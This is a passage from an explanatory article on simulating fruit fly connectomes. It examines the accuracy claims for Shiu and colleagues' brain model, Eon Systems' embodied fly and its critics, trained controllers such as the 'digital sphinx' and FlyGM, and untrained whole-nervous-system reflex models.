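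The model also predicted a difference that synapse counts alone would not suggest. Of two groups of Johnston's organ neurons, JO-CE and JO-F, only JO-CE strongly excited aBN1 in the model, although both connect directly to it, through 103 and 78 synapses respectively. Recordings from living flies confirmed this. In the model, JO-F also excites three neurons that inhibit aBN1, which may explain the difference. Silencing those three neurons allowed JO-F to drive aBN1 in the model, but Shiu and colleagues had not yet tried this in a fly.

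### What the accuracy figures count

People quote two accuracy figures for this model, 91% and 95%. The first is the paper's overall figure for the 164 predictions that Shiu and colleagues could check against experiments.

Most of those predictions came from one large screen. The researchers identified 106 cell types from the feeding region in the connectome, activated each with light in ten flies and watched for the rostrum to lift. They compared the results with what MN9 did in the model when they drove the same cell types at 50 spikes per second:

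| | Rostrum lifted in flies | Rostrum did not lift |
|---|---|---|
| **MN9 fired in the model** | 10 | 1 |
| **MN9 stayed silent in the model** | 4 | 91 |

The model was right about 101 of the 106 cell types, or 95%. This is probably the source of the figure used by Eon Systems, a company that has since connected the model to a simulated body. Eon announced in March 2026 that the model "predicted motor behavior at 95% accuracy", as reposted in Human Progress' *The first multi behavior brain upload*. Shiu, now Eon's head of engineering, and his co-authors had described the screen's accuracy only as greater than 90%.

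Most cell types do nothing to the proboscis, so the 95% is less impressive than it sounds. Only 14 of the 106 lifted the rostrum, and a model that always predicted "no" would have scored 87%. A more informative result is that the model found 10 of the 14 with only one false alarm, whereas 11 cell types picked at random would have included one or two. The result also depends somewhat on how strongly the modeller stimulates the neurons. At 200 spikes per second, the model gave five more false alarms.

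Without the screen, the model's overall accuracy falls to 84%. If the 164 predictions include all 106 cell types from the screen, 58 predictions remain, and the model got about 49 of them right. These 58 are probably a fairer measure, though many concern neurons that the same laboratory had already studied.

Nearly all of these are yes-or-no predictions about whether a neuron responds to a taste, drives a motor neuron or is needed for a response. They do not measure how accurately the model reproduces the timing of spikes or the movement of the proboscis, and they cover almost nothing outside feeding and grooming. The 95% figure therefore does not mean that the model reproduces 95% of a fly's behaviour or brain activity.

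The predictions do not depend on very precise tuning. When Shiu and colleagues made every synapse 30% weaker or stronger and adjusted the sensory input to compensate, accuracy over the 164 predictions fell to 85% or 88%, though weaker synapses made water much less effective at driving MN9. Changing the strength of inhibition by half in either direction gave an accuracy of 88% or 89%. Whether a connection excites or inhibits seems to matter more than its exact strength. Making glutamate excitatory raised the share of ineffective cell types that wrongly drove MN9 from 1% to 16%.

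Asis later ran a modified version of the model on the full FlyWire map and reproduced 8 of 13 benchmark results from the original. One failure probably occurred because Asis dropped the weakest connections, which reduced the response to faint sugar stimuli.

### Limits and favourable conditions

The model has no spontaneous activity, hunger, learning or body. For the water tests, the researchers kept the living flies in a drying chamber for three hours to make them thirsty. The model has no thirst, so the researchers had to choose how fast its water neurons fired.

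The model has no body, so its feeding reflex ends at a motor neuron and its grooming reflex at a descending neuron. The signal takes much the same route as in a fly, and nobody hand-coded the response, but the model produces no movement to check. Minnick and colleagues have since repeated the sugar test on a connectome that includes the nerve cord.

Shiu and colleagues chose feeding partly because the whole path, from taste neurons to motor neurons, lies within the mapped brain. Years of experiments had also identified many of the neurons, so the model could be compared with known results. Feeding and grooming each begin with a distinct stimulus and need only a few steps to reach their output, so it matters less that every neuron in the model starts out silent. The feeding circuit also makes little use of serotonin, dopamine and octopamine, the transmitters that the model handles worst. Of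 the 613 neurons that responded to the four kinds of taste, the classifier assigned only about 5% to these transmitters.

Grooming also suited a brain model without a body because a fly does not need to feel one body part move in order to move the others. Özdil, Arreguit and colleagues amputated flies' forelegs or antennae, or fixed their heads in place, and found that the remaining parts still moved together as usual (*Centralized brain networks underlie body part coordination during grooming*, 2024). Leaving out the body therefore matters less here than it would for a behaviour that needs constant feedback.

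Shiu and colleagues expect the model to do badly in circuits with a lot of ongoing inhibition, neuromodulation or signalling outside synapses. They cite the poor match between wiring and activity in the worm as a warning. Their good results are therefore weak evidence of how well the same method would work for hunger or learning.

### Later work on grooming

A command to groom starts several coordinated movements. When a fly cleans one antenna, it rolls its head to bring that antenna within reach and lifts the other out of the way while both forelegs sweep. Özdil and colleagues built a model of the grooming network from the connectome to find the neurons that coordinate these movements. Unlike the model of Shiu and colleagues, theirs was trained to reproduce the movements. One of the model's predictions was that inhibitory neurons called c23 suppress competing movements. When the researchers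 tested this by activating the neurons with light, flies stopped grooming almost immediately (John, 2026, *Searching for Links Between Brain and Behavior in the Fruit Fly*).

The leg movements also depend on circuits in the nerve cord, which FlyWire does not include. *Inhibitory circuits control leg movements during Drosophila grooming* models some of these circuits. It represents groups of neurons instead of single cells and uses synapse counts to set the strength of the connections between groups.

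The largest addition to the brain's part of the circuit is a map of the touch neurons on the head. The Johnston's organ senses touch, but so do hundreds of bristles on the fly's head, each with its own sensory neuron. In *A comprehensive mechanosensory connectome reveals a somatotopically organized neural circuit architecture*, Calle-Schuler, Santana-Cruz and colleagues (2026) traced the connections of the bristle neurons on the left side of the head, in the same brain that FlyWire maps. They found 484 partner neurons, counting only connections of at least five synapses.

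Bristles that are close together on the head tend to connect to the same neurons, and distant ones do not. The pattern is clearest in a family of 21 excitatory neurons that develop from the same kind of stem cell and all receive input from the bristles. This family includes the three aBN2 neurons. A fly grooms its antennae when these neurons are active, and two of the three get most of their bristle input from the antennae. Calle-Schuler and colleagues propose that other members of the family aim the legs at other parts of the head in the same way.

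The map also helps explain how JO-F neurons can make a fly groom even though they barely excite aBN1. Of the Johnston's organ groups compared, only JO-F connects to aBN2 and aDN2 as well as aBN1, so its signal can probably bypass aBN1.

A fly covered in dust cleans its head in a particular order, starting with the eyes. The number of synapses does not explain this order. The 35 touch neurons on the taste bristles of the proboscis have 45% of all the head bristle neurons' synapses, while 405 neurons from the eyes have 9%. Calle-Schuler and colleagues think the order may depend on inhibition, which makes up most of the input to the bristle neurons. Much of this inhibition comes from neurons that the bristle neurons excite. It arrives on the bristle neurons' outgoing fibres, where it could weaken their signal before it reaches other neurons. Some of the inhibitory connections run from the eyes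 to the antennae, as this explanation requires, but others run the opposite way.

Calle-Schuler and colleagues studied the wiring without simulating it, and most of their proposals still need tests in living flies. The brain model of Shiu and colleagues would be poorly suited to testing the proposal about inhibition, because it treats each neuron as a single point and so cannot represent inhibition of a fibre's output separately from inhibition of the whole cell.

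## Simulated flies that move through trained controllers

The brain model of Shiu and colleagues ends at a motor neuron or a descending neuron, so producing movement requires a model of the rest of the fly. In March 2026 Eon Systems released a video in which the brain model steers a simulated body. The fly walks across a sandy arena towards slices of banana, stops to clean its antennae, walks on and begins to eat. A cloud of dots in the shape of a fly's brain flickers beside it.

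Eon's co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross wrote that the behaviours were "driven by the emulated brain's own circuit dynamics", according to Futurism. In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, the chief executive, Andregg (2026), credited the fly with "91% behavior accuracy" and said this took only the graph of connections, the synapse counts, a map of which neurons excite and which inhibit, and the leaky integrate-and-fire rule. He did not say what the 91% measured, but it is probably the overall score of Shiu and colleagues' brain model, which had no body. Neither Andregg's post nor Eon's later technical account compares the simulated fly's movements with those of a living fly.

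Andregg's list also omits the software that moves the legs, which could walk before anyone connected a brain to it.

### How the Eon fly works

Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) appeared two days after Andregg's post and is much more careful. The body is NeuroMechFly, a published simulation with 87 joints whose shape comes from an X-ray scan of a real fly. A physics engine called MuJoCo works out the forces and contacts. Brain and body take turns in a loop:

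1. Something in the arena stimulates the fly, and the program activates matching sensory neurons in the brain model. Sugar on the legs or proboscis drives taste neurons, and virtual dust drives touch neurons in the antennae.
2. The brain model calculates its response over 15 ms.
3. The program reads a few output neurons as commands. The descending neuron oDN1 sets forward speed, DNa01 and DNa02 steer, and aDN1 starts antennal grooming. The motor neuron MN9 starts feeding.
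4. Controllers in the body carry out the commands for 15 ms. The movement changes what the fly senses, and the loop starts again.

The simulation uses the measured wiring in the second step, where activity spreads from the antennal neurons to aDN1 and from the taste neurons to MN9, as it did in Shiu and colleagues' tests without a body.

Engineers supplied most of the rest, including how fast a given amount of sugar should make the taste neurons fire and how sharply the fly should turn for a given amount of firing in DNa02. The company says it chose these mappings by hand, somewhat arbitrarily. Reading a firing rate also takes some judgment, because a neuron that fires 100 times a second produces only one or two spikes in 15 ms. The program must either average over several turns of the loop or use a very coarse signal.

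The walking comes from slightly modified NeuroMechFly controllers, which had learned to imitate the gait of real flies. In a living fly, the nerve cord turns a command such as "forward" into coordinated steps. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, a critique from the newsletter Preserving Hope, points out that this takes about 15,000 neurons, none of which are in Eon's model. Eon compares its few descending neurons to a car's steering wheel, accelerator and brake, which let you predict where the car will go without simulating the engine. The comparison is fair, but it also means that the brain model only sets the fly's direction and speed.

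Vision contributes even less. Eon used a separate model of the fly's visual system, which Lappalainen and colleagues built from the wiring of 64 cell types and trained on a visual task. The program feeds this model's activity into the corresponding neurons of the main brain model, but Eon calls the result "somewhat 'decorative'" because it hardly affects what the fly does. According to Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*, the flickering dots in the video show activity from the visual model, which would mean they show the part of the simulated brain with the least influence over the body.

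The company says the brain model lacks features such as learning and hunger, and it lists several limits of the link to the body. The interface uses only a handful of the more than 1,000 descending neurons, and in a real fly many of these work in groups, with some recruiting others. The brain model and body exchange data every 15 ms, which may be too slow for some behaviours. In the brain model, neurons that detect an approaching object activate escape neurons, but Eon had not yet connected the escape neurons to a movement. Eon also warns against treating the demonstration as proof that structure alone can produce a fly's whole range of behaviour.

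### What the video is evidence for

*No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* argues that the video would look much the same if a short script replaced the connectome. The script would have the fly groom if there is dust, feed if there is sugar, and otherwise walk forward. NeuroMechFly's developers had already shown a similar performance without a connectome.

Carboncopies Foundation, which promotes research on brain emulation, adds that a body with built-in balance and gait can walk reasonably well even when the signals it receives are badly timed. The arena makes the task even easier, because the fly meets one stimulus at a time and each may have only one sensible response.

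Srinivas Turaga, a neuroscientist at the Janelia Research Campus and a co-author of the visual model, told The Transmitter that any random network connected to NeuroMechFly in this way might produce a walking fly (*‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*). This is plausible for walking, since any activity in oDN1 would start the legs moving, but less so for feeding, because MN9 almost never fired in Shiu and colleagues' shuffled networks. A fly with a shuffled brain would therefore probably walk well and rarely eat. Eon could check this by running its loop with shuffled wiring, but has not reported doing so. When the video came out, the company had published code for the brain model but not for the link between brain and body, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*.

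So the wiring probably did help select the behaviours, but the video is poor evidence of this because a viewer cannot tell this fly from one that runs on the script. The tests that Shiu and colleagues ran on the brain alone are still better evidence.

Some people close to Eon were uneasy about the word "upload". Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* reports that Kenneth Hayworth, an adviser to the company, said he had advised against declaring an upload without very good evidence. Shiu told The Transmitter that the result was "not a full blown copy of a fly" and that he might prefer "digital twin" or "embodied model".

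### A worm's brain in a fly's body

About two weeks after the announcement, Bing Wen Brunton and colleagues at the University of Washington posted an absurd model as a reply. *The digital sphinx* describes a simulated fly that walks while a nematode's nervous system controls it. The group had begun the project in December, before the video appeared, and hurried to finish it afterwards.

The sphinx feeds readings from 148 sensors on the fly's body through random connections into a network based on the worm's 302 neurons, so a signal from a leg joint may reach any neuron. The worm network has fixed weights. An artificial neural network, the decoder, then converts the activity of the worm's motor neurons into commands for 42 leg actuators, seven per leg.

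Only the decoder is trained, using proximal policy optimisation, which tries small variations in the commands and makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Commands score higher when they make the simulated legs move more like a real fly's. After training, the sphinx walked realistically, although a worm's wiring did not evolve to control legs.

The reason is easier to see in symbols. In outline, the model is

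x(t+1) = f(W x(t) + U s(t))

a(t) = D(x(t))

where s is the list of sensor readings, x is the activity of the worm's neurons and a is the list of leg commands. W holds the worm's connections and U the random ones from the sensors. Both stay fixed while training adjusts D, the decoder.

Each neuron's activity is a mixture of recent sensor readings. The mixture needn't mean anything to a worm, but it has to differ when the fly's posture differs so that the decoder can learn which command belongs with which pattern. If one pattern occurs when the left front leg is forward and another when it is back, training can link each to the right movement. The legs then move, which changes the sensor readings and produces a new pattern. Engineers deliberately use the same method in reservoir computing, where they train a readout on top of a fixed, often random, network.

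Brunton and colleagues conclude that realistic behaviour provides very little evidence about a brain model when a trained network stands between it and the body. They think a randomly connected network could have worked just as well as the worm's brain, because all the learning happens in the decoder. They want modellers to use measured biological properties where possible and to test the resulting predictions in animals.

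The sphinx is not a reconstruction of Eon's fly. The Transmitter reports that Eon joined its components with deep reinforcement learning, but Eon Systems says the controllers learned by imitation and people set the connections to the brain by hand. The two designs can therefore mislead in different ways. The sphinx's decoder learned to use a particular wrong brain. Eon's controllers learned nothing from the brain model, so they couldn't adapt to its errors, but they could walk without it.

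### What the reviewers objected to

The journal eLife published the paper with three anonymous reviews. All three reviewers welcomed the warning, and all three wanted more from it.

Brunton and colleagues did not run the obvious controls. They said a random network would do equally well but did not test one, and they did not shuffle the worm's connections. This hardly matters for the warning, since a worm's connectome is already about as unsuitable a brain for a fly as there could be. It matters more for the explanation. If random networks had failed where the worm's succeeded, the worm's wiring would have been contributing something, and the sphinx would have revealed something unexpected that worms and flies have in common.

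Two reviewers guessed that the decoder may have found a useful rhythm in the worm's network and passed it on to the legs, since worms crawl by bending rhythmically and flies walk by stepping rhythmically. One of them suspected that this would be harder with visual navigation, or with a circuit that has to hold a direction in memory. The brief pilot experiment on the fly's compass circuit provides a little evidence against this, because trained networks with shuffled wiring managed to hold a heading, which is not a rhythmic task.

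The hardest objection concerns how to judge a more realistic model. Brunton and colleagues knew theirs was meaningless because they had used a worm's connectome. The paper offers no test for whether a trained model would be meaningful if it used a fly's connectome and properly connected sensors. One reviewer suggested looking at how many neurons the solution uses, since a biologically meaningful one might use few, whereas the sphinx's used many. Another thought the task might be too easy, because nobody had measured how complex a short stretch of walking is. If almost any system can imitate it, success would prove little even for a model built entirely from biological data.

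Two proposed tests offer partial answers. Benjamin Cowley of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory told The Transmitter that modellers should ask whether a randomly connected connectome could produce the same behaviour. Carboncopies Foundation would instead check the model's internal activity, for instance whether its compass neurons behave like a living fly's. A wrong model is less likely to pass the second test, provided it was not trained on the recordings used for comparison. But that test needs recordings from many neurons in behaving flies, whereas the first needs only computer time.

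### A trained controller with controls

*Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents FlyGM, a trained controller wired like the FlyWire connectome. FlyGM makes a simulated fly body called flybody walk, turn and fly. The researchers also ran shuffled and random networks.

FlyGM relies more on training than the sphinx does. An encoder compresses 1,253 inputs into 32 numbers and passes them to the brain's sensory neurons. Of those inputs, 455 describe the path the body is supposed to follow, information that no real fly receives. Each neuron's state is a list of 32 numbers instead of a voltage. At every step, each neuron adds up its partners' states, weighted by synapse count and sign, and a small network shared by all neurons computes the neuron's new state from the sum. The network also uses a trained "descriptor"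 for each neuron, which stands in for properties that the connectome lacks, such as excitability. A decoder turns the states of the neurons that lead out of the brain into 59 commands for the body. FlyWire doesn't include the nerve cord, so the decoder does the nerve cord's job, as the controllers do in Eon's fly.

FlyGM first learned to copy an ordinary artificial network that could already control the body, and then improved by trial and error. The network it copied had no connectome, so fly wiring is not necessary for this kind of walking, but Jin and colleagues asked whether it helps.

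They compared FlyGM with three alternatives trained in the same way. One was a rewired connectome in which every neuron kept its number of incoming and outgoing connections. Another was a random graph with the same number of neurons and connections, and the last was an ordinary layered network. The table gives the average error in the body's direction, in degrees, including a version of FlyGM that ignores synapse counts and signs:

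| Controller | Straight, 2 cm/s | Straight, 3 cm/s | Turning at 4 rad/s | Turning at 7 rad/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlyGM | 5.0 | 5.6 | 6.4 | 8.3 |
| FlyGM without counts or signs | 4.9 | 5.9 | 6.9 | 11.0 |
| Rewired connectome | 7.8 | 7.8 | 9.7 | 13.6 |
| Random graph | 12.1 | 11.3 | 17.5 | 125.4 |
| Ordinary network | 6.8 | 7.2 | 8.9 | 13.9 |

The real wiring performed best in every condition and learned faster during the copying stage. The random graph roughly kept its course on a straight path but lost its direction completely in the fastest turn, at about 400 degrees a second. So training doesn't make every network equally good, which is evidence against the strongest version of the sphinx's lesson.

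The comparison between FlyGM and the rewired connectome is not quite fair, however, because FlyGM used synapse counts and signs, while every connection in the rewired and random graphs had a strength of one. A fairer comparison uses the version of FlyGM without counts and signs. This version still outperforms the rewired graph by 1.9 to 2.9 degrees in every condition, so the pattern of connections does seem to help. But in the fastest turn its lead is only 2.6 degrees, compared with 5.3 for the full FlyGM, so about half of the full model's advantage there came from the synapse counts and signs. Minnick and colleagues' stricter shuffle, which preserves both, would have avoided this problem.

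Jin and colleagues also say that FlyGM beats all the alternatives even when they simplify or remove its descriptors. In the fastest turn, without counts and signs, those versions had errors of 13.2 and 13.4 degrees, against 13.6 for the rewired graph, which is a tie given the spread of about 0.7 between runs. The comparison is slightly unfair to FlyGM, because the rewired graph still had its own descriptors. The comparison with five standard graph networks is less useful, because the group had to cut those networks to between 4 and 16 numbers per neuron to fit them in one graphics card's memory, while FlyGM kept 32.

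The advantage of two or three degrees could come from the detailed wiring or merely from the brain's broad layout. More than half of the neurons in FlyWire belong to the visual system. Shuffling connections without regard to cell type would connect many of these visual neurons directly to the neurons that lead out of the brain, and the controller would have to learn to ignore them. Swapping partners only within a cell type, as Muñoz Arias did, would distinguish between the two explanations.

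Jin and colleagues also attribute differences between neuron classes to the wiring. In the trained FlyGM, sensory, central and motor neurons behaved differently from one another, while in the random graph all classes behaved much alike. This is not very surprising, because neurons of every class in a random graph have statistically the same connections, so there is little reason for them to differ. The rewired connectome would have been a more demanding comparison.

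FlyGM is still not a model of how a fly walks. For example, it treats glutamate as excitatory, an assumption that spoiled several of the feeding predictions of Shiu and colleagues' untrained model. FlyGM walks well anyway, presumably because training compensates. Its success therefore can't be used to determine whether glutamate is excitatory or inhibitory, which is the kind of question a brain model ought to help answer.

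### Fly connectomes playing video games

In September 2026, after the release of the MaleCNS map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord, hobbyists began to connect the map's 166,700 neurons to video games. Alex Wormuth used it to play Doom. According to Wormuth's post, reproduced by Gizmodo (2026), each frame stimulates sensory neurons, the resulting activity operates the controls, and damage to the player stimulates two dopamine neurons called PPL101 "as reinforcement". HotHardware's *Google Mapped A Fruit Fly Brain* describes this as both rewarding survival and punishing mistakes, but Wormuth's post mentions only damage. A model can learn from the stimulation of dopamine neurons only if it also has a rule for changing its synapses.

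Jessica Paquette linked the same connectome to Super Mario 64, where Mario jumped around and repeatedly walked into walls. Other developers used it in Minecraft and in Beat Saber, a game about slicing blocks in time to music.

These games depend on vision, which a network of leaky integrate-and-fire neurons simulates particularly badly. *Fly Rig Anatomy* (2026), a technical page by the builder of a small walking machine that runs on the same connectome, traces the problem to the early stages of the visual system. In a living fly, many cells there pass on graded signals instead of spiking. In the spiking model, the signal from the eye gets through the first relay, the lamina, but is lost in the next, the medulla. The neurons that should carry visual information to the central brain fired at 0.9 spikes per second whatever the image.

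The game developers tried to get around this by adding current. The Doom model applies a steady 12 mV to the lamina, and the Mario model adds background drive and noise to every neuron. With Shiu and colleagues' constants, 12 mV is well above the 7 mV gap between rest and threshold, and would by itself make a neuron fire about 50 times a second. The added current produces firing that inhibition can then reduce, but much of that firing is unrelated to the game. Even so, both projects reported silent or weak responses further along the pathway.

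The builder of the walking machine bypassed the inactive stages by using ordinary image-processing software to detect movement in a webcam picture and feeding the result directly into the fly's motion-sensitive neurons. The wiring after those neurons then works better. An expanding image makes the Giant Fiber, the neuron that triggers escape, fire at 132 spikes per second.

A second problem was that any stimulus above about 7 mV set off a loop of some 410 cells in the smell and learning centres. These cells then each fired about 400 times a second without stopping, close to the maximum of about 450 that the model's 2.2 ms refractory period allows. The loop kept the rest of the network active at around 12 spikes per second, so a game control wired to such a network could respond to old activity as easily as to the current frame.

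When a demonstration did play well, training was usually responsible. Mineault looked for the demonstrations' source code and concluded that most of those he could find did not show a full loop from sensation to movement. The creator of the Beat Saber player said that it was overtrained on one track and could not play others. It made little use of what it saw, so it had more or less memorised the song. In other projects, developers trained a very flexible controller on top of the connectome or adjusted the connectome's connections by backpropagation, the standard method for training artificial networks. Mineault says of those projects that "the connectome is beside the point". He liked the projects as a way for the public to play with real scientific data, but he considers a full sensorimotor loop through an intact connectome an unsolved research problem.

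## Reflexes and navigation from an untrained fly nervous system

FlyWire, the connectome Eon used for its simulated fly, ends at the neck. Two newer connectomes, BANC and MaleCNS, include the nerve cord, so a modeller can follow a signal from a sense organ to the motor neurons of a leg or a wing. In late 2026, Minnick et al. and Muñoz Arias simulated these connectomes as spiking networks without training them. Both found reflexes that depend on the measured wiring, but they disagree about why one of the simulated flies could find food by smell.

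### Brain and nerve cord in one map

*Nature* published the female map, BANC (Brain And Nerve Cord), in June 2026, in Bates, Phelps and colleagues' *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome*. They report that 155 proofreaders spent 38.6 person-years correcting it. *Cell* published the male map, MaleCNS, in September 2026, in Berg, Beckett and colleagues' *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome*. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* describes MaleCNS as the largest brain map so far. Earlier projects had mapped the brain and the nerve cord in different animals, and researchers had matched only a minority of the roughly 3,100 neurons that run between brain and cord.

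The nerve cord matters for reflexes because it contains the motor neurons of the legs and wings. It also adjusts movements to what the fly senses at that moment, according to *Organization of circuits linking descending input to motor output*. Bates and colleagues estimated from the wiring how strongly each neuron could influence every other. Sensory neurons had the most influence on motor neurons in the same part of the body, so the nervous system looks like a set of short local loops with weaker links between them. Rachel Wilson, a member of the team, told The Transmitter (*Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals*) that "most actions are probably driven by these local loops". The estimate does not account for whether a connection excites or inhibits, so it is provisional. If it is right, a model built from the wiring should be better at local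 reflexes than at whole-body behaviour.

Both maps have gaps. In BANC, only 18% of the detected synapses have an identified neuron on both sides, and most neurons in the left half of the visual system have no cell type. A function that works in MaleCNS may therefore fail in BANC only because the data are incomplete. A sex difference is a less likely explanation for a missing reflex, since Berg and colleagues found that the sensory and motor neurons are largely alike in males and females.

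### Fifteen known pathways

Minnick and colleagues ran BANC with the same equations and constants as Shiu and colleagues' brain model. Before giving the network a body, they tested 15 pathways whose roles biologists already know by stimulating one group of neurons and recording the neurons it should affect. They set the criteria for each test in advance. A pathway passed if the stimulus had a clear effect, that effect fell by more than half in a shuffled network, and the response matched the fly's behaviour in a specified way.

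| Outcome | Pathways |
|---|---|
| Full pass (7) | sugar to the proboscis motor neuron MN9; bitter suppressing that response; the visual neurons LPLC2 to the giant fibre, an escape neuron; LPLC2 and LC4 together to the giant fibre; steering by DNa02; steering by PFL3; front-leg grooming by DNg12 |
| Partial or conditional (4) | giant fibre to the jump muscle; steering by DNa01; walking by DNp09; backward walking by MDN |
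| Fail (4) | sugar on the legs to MN9; LC4 alone to the giant fibre; retreat by LC16; courtship pursuit by LC10a |

Some of the seven passes are stronger than others. The two giant fibre tests are almost the same, because adding LC4 to LPLC2 only raised the giant fibre's rate from 45 to 48 spikes per second. The sugar response was very weak. MN9 fired 1.9 times a second when the sugar neurons received 200 spikes per second, and not at all at 100. On FlyWire, the same equations give more than 90 spikes per second at an input of 200. Muñoz Arias also used BANC, but with a different selection of cells and synapses, and got about half the FlyWire response.

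The bitter result is more impressive because Minnick and colleagues had predicted that it would fail. Most of the neurons that link bitter taste directly to MN9 are excitatory, yet bitter input suppressed the response to sugar. Shuffling only the outgoing connections of the bitter neurons removed the suppression. The Ir94e neurons also silenced MN9, more completely than the bitter neurons did, but in Shiu and colleagues' experiments on living flies they had the weaker effect.

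The model's passes on steering are doubtful. A fly turns towards the side on which DNa02 is active, and the test required DNa02 to increase leg motor neuron activity on that side. It did, but in the simulated body stronger leg activity on one side turns the fly the other way. In a living fly, DNa02 shortens the steps on its own side, which a model cannot reproduce if the leg neurons are already silent. When Minnick and colleagues added random input of 2 spikes per second to every neuron, DNa02 did reduce activity on its own side, but the reduction narrowly missed their threshold.

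Steering in the body also improved when the smell neurons supplied some background activity. With every steering rule in the interface switched off, driving the left DNa01 neuron turned the fly 116 degrees to the left, and driving the right one turned it 150 degrees to the right. But at 2 spikes per second, the background activity that made steering more lifelike also impaired feeding, because the weak sugar response no longer met its criterion.

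Minnick and colleagues conclude that a pathway can make its target fire when it supplies about 2% or more of the target's input synapses. Every pathway they tested above that level did so at some strength of stimulation, and seven that supplied 0.03% or less did not. But they tested only one pathway between those values, and the evidence above 2% comes mostly from inputs to the giant fibre.

The share of a target's input is also an odd measure for a network that starts out silent, because the other synapses do nothing. If n synapses receive r spikes per second each, they raise the target's voltage on average by

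n × r × 0.275 mV × 0.005 s

n × r must be about 5,100 to cover the 7 mV from rest to threshold. That takes 127 synapses at 40 spikes per second, or 64 at 80 spikes per second. Random fluctuations make firing somewhat easier, and inhibition makes it harder. This would explain why LC4, which supplies 2.2% of the giant fibre's input, failed at 40 spikes per second and worked at 80. The 2% figure is probably a useful guide to where this model works, but the boundary depends on how strongly the experimenter stimulates the neurons and may differ in a real fly.

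### The missing link in the escape reflex

The escape circuit shows how one missing connection can break a reflex. When a dark shape expands in a fly's view, the visual neurons LC4 and LPLC2 excite the giant fibres, a pair of large descending neurons. A spike in a giant fibre triggers a fast take-off by exciting TTMn, the motor neuron of the jump muscle. In the model, the signal reached the giant fibres but not TTMn.

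The BANC map has only 13 chemical synapses from the giant fibres to the two TTMn neurons, 8 on one side and 5 on the other. These make up 0.5% of TTMn's input. With the model's constants, a spike through eight synapses raises TTMn's voltage by about 0.35 mV, a twentieth of what it needs to fire. In a living fly, the giant fibres also connect to TTMn through gap junctions, which are missing from the map.

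Minnick and colleagues added an ordinary connection on each side to stand in for the gap junction. TTMn began to respond when this connection was equivalent to 104 synapses, and fired once for every giant fibre spike at 208. This is consistent with the arithmetic. A single spike through 104 extra synapses raises the voltage by a little under 5 mV, so TTMn needs two spikes close together, whereas 208 is well over the 162 synapses that allow one spike to fire a resting neuron. They also tried 52 synapses, which would be about 4% of TTMn's input, but this was not enough, so even in this model a pathway can supply more than 2% of a neuron's input and still fail to make it fire.

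Muñoz Arias added a more direct link, which raises TTMn's voltage by 10.5 mV 0.1 ms after each giant fibre spike. TTMn needs only 7 mV to fire, so it fired every time. The delay was 0.2 ms, against about 0.3 ms in real flies. The same repair did not start the wings. The flight muscles' motor neurons fired in response to at most half of the giant fibre's spikes in MaleCNS and none in BANC.

Both modellers could repair the simulated jump because biologists had already found the gap junction in living flies. If a reflex depends on a gap junction that nobody has found, the model will fail, and modellers won't be able to tell from the failure what is missing.

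### Reflexes in a simulated body

Muñoz Arias connected both BANC and MaleCNS to simulated bodies. Readings such as joint angle set the firing rates of matching sensory neurons, and motor neuron spikes produced a turning force at a joint. When a later experiment needed something the network could not do, Muñoz Arias added an engineered substitute and labelled it as such.

With no stand-in, sugar on the labellum (the tip of the proboscis) made the proboscis extend in all five runs with each connectome. The feeding response now ends in a movement instead of a spike in MN9. The movement was more complete with MaleCNS, where the outer segment, the haustellum, also extended.

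The leg reflex is a better test, because nobody tuned the synapse strengths to produce it. When something bends an insect's leg, sensory neurons in the leg activate the muscles that resist. Muñoz Arias pushed the joint between the femur and the tibia for 200 ms, with the leg's motors on and then off. Near the end of the push, having the motors on reduced the joint's movement by 27% in MaleCNS and 12% in BANC. In MaleCNS, bending the leg activated the motor neurons that straighten it, and straightening it activated those that bend it. In BANC, only the second response appeared. Reversing how the sensory neurons respond to movement reversed the effect, as expected if the circuit resists movement.

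Muñoz Arias then replaced the simulated muscles. The four kinds of actuator were a simple source of force, a source acting through a spring and damper, a pair of muscles that can only pull, and a geared electric motor. Mixed bodies had motors on some legs or joints and muscles on the others. For each actuator the program checked that

change in stored energy = energy supplied − energy lost − energy delivered to the joint

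and this balanced almost exactly, so the resistance is not an error in the physics. The reflex survived all 20 settings in MaleCNS and 19 of 20 in BANC. The exception had motors on the joint under test and muscles everywhere else.

The reflex is less robust than the figure of 39 out of 40 suggests. It counted as surviving if it reduced movement by a little more than 10% in the typical case, and Muñoz Arias chose this measure after seeing some of the data. In a separate series of tests, strong damping between the motor and the joint abolished the reflex in both connectomes. The reflex also required sensory neurons that could fire at up to 200 spikes per second, which is a guess, and it did not appear when the limit was 100. The experiment does show that the reflex doesn't depend on one particular muscle model.

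To see which parts of the wiring matter, Muñoz Arias shuffled the networks at five levels:

- R0 swaps the receiving neurons across the whole nervous system.
- R1 swaps them only within a broad class, such as interneurons on the left of the nerve cord.
- R2 swaps them only within a cell type.
- R2seg does the same but also keeps each connection in its own leg segment.
- W keeps every connection and shuffles the synapse counts.

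The feeding response survived R2, almost vanished under W, and disappeared under R0 and R1. With the more detailed actuators, the leg reflex was stronger in the real network than in every R2 and W network, so exact partners within a type seem to matter as well as synapse counts. In BANC, however, this difference vanished with the simplest actuator, so the result of a shuffle may depend on the body attached to the network.

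MaleCNS also responded to looming objects. A disc expanding on one side made the giant fibre on that side fire more than 110 times a second. A separate detector signals take-off when the giant fibre spikes twice within 10 ms, a rule Muñoz Arias chose after a single-spike rule gave false alarms. It signalled take-off in every run with an expanding disc and never with a receding one. A rotating striped drum also triggered take-off in 18 of 20 runs, so the signal is not specific to threats. BANC never signalled take-off. The early stages of vision came from Lappalainen and colleagues' trained model. Muñoz Arias lists the response to looming among the results that need the real wiring, but it persisted in every R2 and W network, so it depends at most on which types of neuron connect.

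### A three-neuron rhythm for walking

Walking needs a rhythm as well as reflexes. Even a headless fly can walk, so the nerve cord must contain a central pattern generator, a circuit that turns a steady command into a repeating output. In *Connectome simulations identify a central pattern generator circuit for fly walking*, Pugliese, Chou and colleagues (2025) looked for this circuit by simulating 4,604 neurons that control the front legs. Unlike *The digital sphinx*, which came from the same laboratories, this work involved no training.

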